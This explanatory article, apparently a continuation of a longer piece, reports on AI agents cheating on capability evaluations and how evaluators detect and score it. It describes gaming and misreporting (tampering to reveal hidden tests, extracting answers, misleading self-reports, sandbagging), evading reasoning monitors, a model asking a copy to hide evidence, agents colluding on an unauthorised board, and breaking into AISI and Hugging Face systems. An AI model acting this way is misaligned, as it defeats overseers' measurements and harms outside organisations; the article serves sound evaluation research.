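With 475 runs, luck typically moves a rate by about 1.4 percentage points. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, but neighbouring models may not differ at all. Dreadnode also tested three of these models and found rates of 22% to 57% without a rule and 4% to 9% under the strictest rule. AISI's figures are closer to the rates Dreadnode found when it forbade cheating.

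AISI found no clear sign that more capable models cheat more or less. It concludes that cheating depends a good deal on the details of a model's training, as well as on its ability. AISI's sample of five models from two companies is too small to rule out a trend, but Dreadnode found none among its 22 models either.

The rates come from a language model that read each run and marked both the whole run and its individual actions. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives. It also checked the monitor against known cases but didn't report how many the monitor missed. If the monitor caught three quarters of the attempts, for example, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 19%.

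AISI also has people review the runs behind the capability scores it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those scores, but reviewers can't rule out cheating they failed to recognise. AISI also warns that pressure to keep up with rapid releases may leave evaluators too little time for this checking. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), capable models may deliberately do worse than they can, so METR's monitors have to look for that as well as for cheating.

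### Asking the model, or reading its reasoning

When AISI asked models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious, the answers were unreliable. Models didn't consistently mention their attempts to cheat, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model described the action accurately but called it permitted, and AISI thinks the model may have misunderstood the rules. A model's denial is therefore very weak evidence that it didn't cheat, though a confession is still useful.

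A model's written reasoning has similar limits. Models often cheated without writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it writes before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the actions that AISI classed as cheating. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

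An agent's reasoning still helps a judge, as Bercovich's results showed, but innocent reasoning doesn't prove that a run was honest, so evaluators also have to check what the agent did.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Once an evaluator has found the cheating, someone must decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a person. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

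P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted concealed source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then calculated the horizon in three ways:

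| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The choice of scoring rule therefore changed the estimate by about as much as 18 months of progress at that rate.

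A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It passes four honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on the other four. If b is 1, the horizon is the length of the task multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures:

- With the cheats as failures, 16 × 4/6 ≈ 11 hours
- With the cheats discarded, 16 × 4/2 = 32 hours
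- With the cheats as successes, 16 × 8/2 = 64 hours

Counting cheats as failures makes the estimate too low whenever the agent cheated on a task it could have done honestly, as Opus 4.8 did in Dreadnode's test. Counting them as successes usually makes the estimate too high, because the agent gets credit for ability it never showed.

Discarding the runs with detected cheating assumes that the remaining runs are typical. If agents cheat mostly when they are stuck, this removes tasks that the agent would mostly have failed, and the estimate is again too high. Undetected cheating still counts as success, which raises all three figures.

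Discarding cheating attempts also removes data that METR couldn't spare. Only five of the 228 tasks in its collection take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Without the cheating attempts, METR had no results for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the confidence interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

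METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, Sol's developer, had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication. METR says this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

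### What a rule does for the score

The same three calculations are possible with Dreadnode's published results, which also show how the models did once they had a rule to follow. The figures below are the share of puzzles passed, averaged over the models:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | No rule | Standard rule | Strictest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
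| Discard | 38.9% | 44.3% | 37.6% |
| Keep the grader's result | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |

Without a rule, the score varies by about 15 points depending on how doubtful runs are counted. With the strictest rule, it varies by only about 3 points, because there are few doubtful runs. Discarding these runs sometimes gives the highest score, because many attempts to cheat fail and discarding them removes failures from the total.

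The honest pass rates under the two rules, 36.0% and 34.4%, are well above the 26.1% found with no rule when cheats are scored as failures. An evaluator who only penalises cheating afterwards may therefore underestimate what a model can do. This is a serious error in a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score may suggest that a model is safe to release.

An average can still hide models that ignore the rule. Grok 4.20 passed four puzzles under the strictest rule, but only one of them honestly, so its score ranges from 4% to 17% depending on how many of the other three count. METR may not be able to solve its own cheating problem with a rule. It thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, but trying different instructions in its 2025 experiments made little difference.

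*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update to its tests, which adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. With more long tasks, cheating on a few should change the estimate less. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them, Newsroom America reports. The researchers found none of the designs useful. An agent can't pass such a task by tampering with a scoring program, but scoring by experts takes time.

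### Penalties in training

Giving a model a zero on an evaluator's test does not by itself change the model. AISI considers training models not to cheat a more fundamental solution, but doubts that this will be easy, since developers have known about the problem for more than a year. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model in training for openly planning to cheat can teach it to hide the plan and cheat anyway.

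METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train Sol against its written reasoning. Sol's obvious misbehaviour even somewhat reassured METR, because OpenAI had noticed it and shared the incidents. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection. In one incident OpenAI reported, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

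The evidence from 2026 that training can reduce cheating comes mainly from comparisons between models. *A 10,000-Trial Taxonomy of What Makes LLM Agents Exploit Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested seven models in sandboxes with exploitable weaknesses. Among four OpenAI models released over eleven months, each newer one exploited the weaknesses less often. The paper calls this consistent with better safety training, but the models also differed in other ways. One older model, GPT-4.1, never exploited a weakness in 1,850 trials.

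The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench measures how often models take improper shortcuts. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, and Grok had the highest at 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Anthropic's earlier models had the highest average rate of any developer in Dreadnode's test without a rule. Opus 5.5's result could mean that Anthropic has since trained its models not to take such shortcuts, but the two tests are too different to establish this.

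Kouremetis and colleagues note that Kunvar Thaman's reward hacking benchmark, which has no internet access, also recorded no exploits by the newest Claude models. It recorded an exploit rate of 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They also cite a finding by Apollo Research and OpenAI that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good scores, makes models pay more attention to what the grader prefers than to what the user wants.

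A better test of whether penalties in training work, which none of these comparisons used, would be to train two copies of one model, penalise cheating in only one of them, and then compare both on tasks with exploits that did not appear in either copy's training.

A falling rate might also mean that models are getting better at avoiding detection. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may have taught models to evade monitors because that is the most efficient way to earn the reward. In its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that in some tests the model evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

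### Gaming that reached other companies

Agents sometimes go outside the test to get a better score. AISI once gave a model a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the setup. The model tried to get into AISI's own systems by writing a program and running it on an outside internet service, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

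A much larger attempt succeeded between 11 and 13 July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the company that had run the Open LLM Leaderboard. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers.

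Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not work out that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended. Scoring the runs as zero could correct the evaluation, but Hugging Face would still have to deal with the intrusion.
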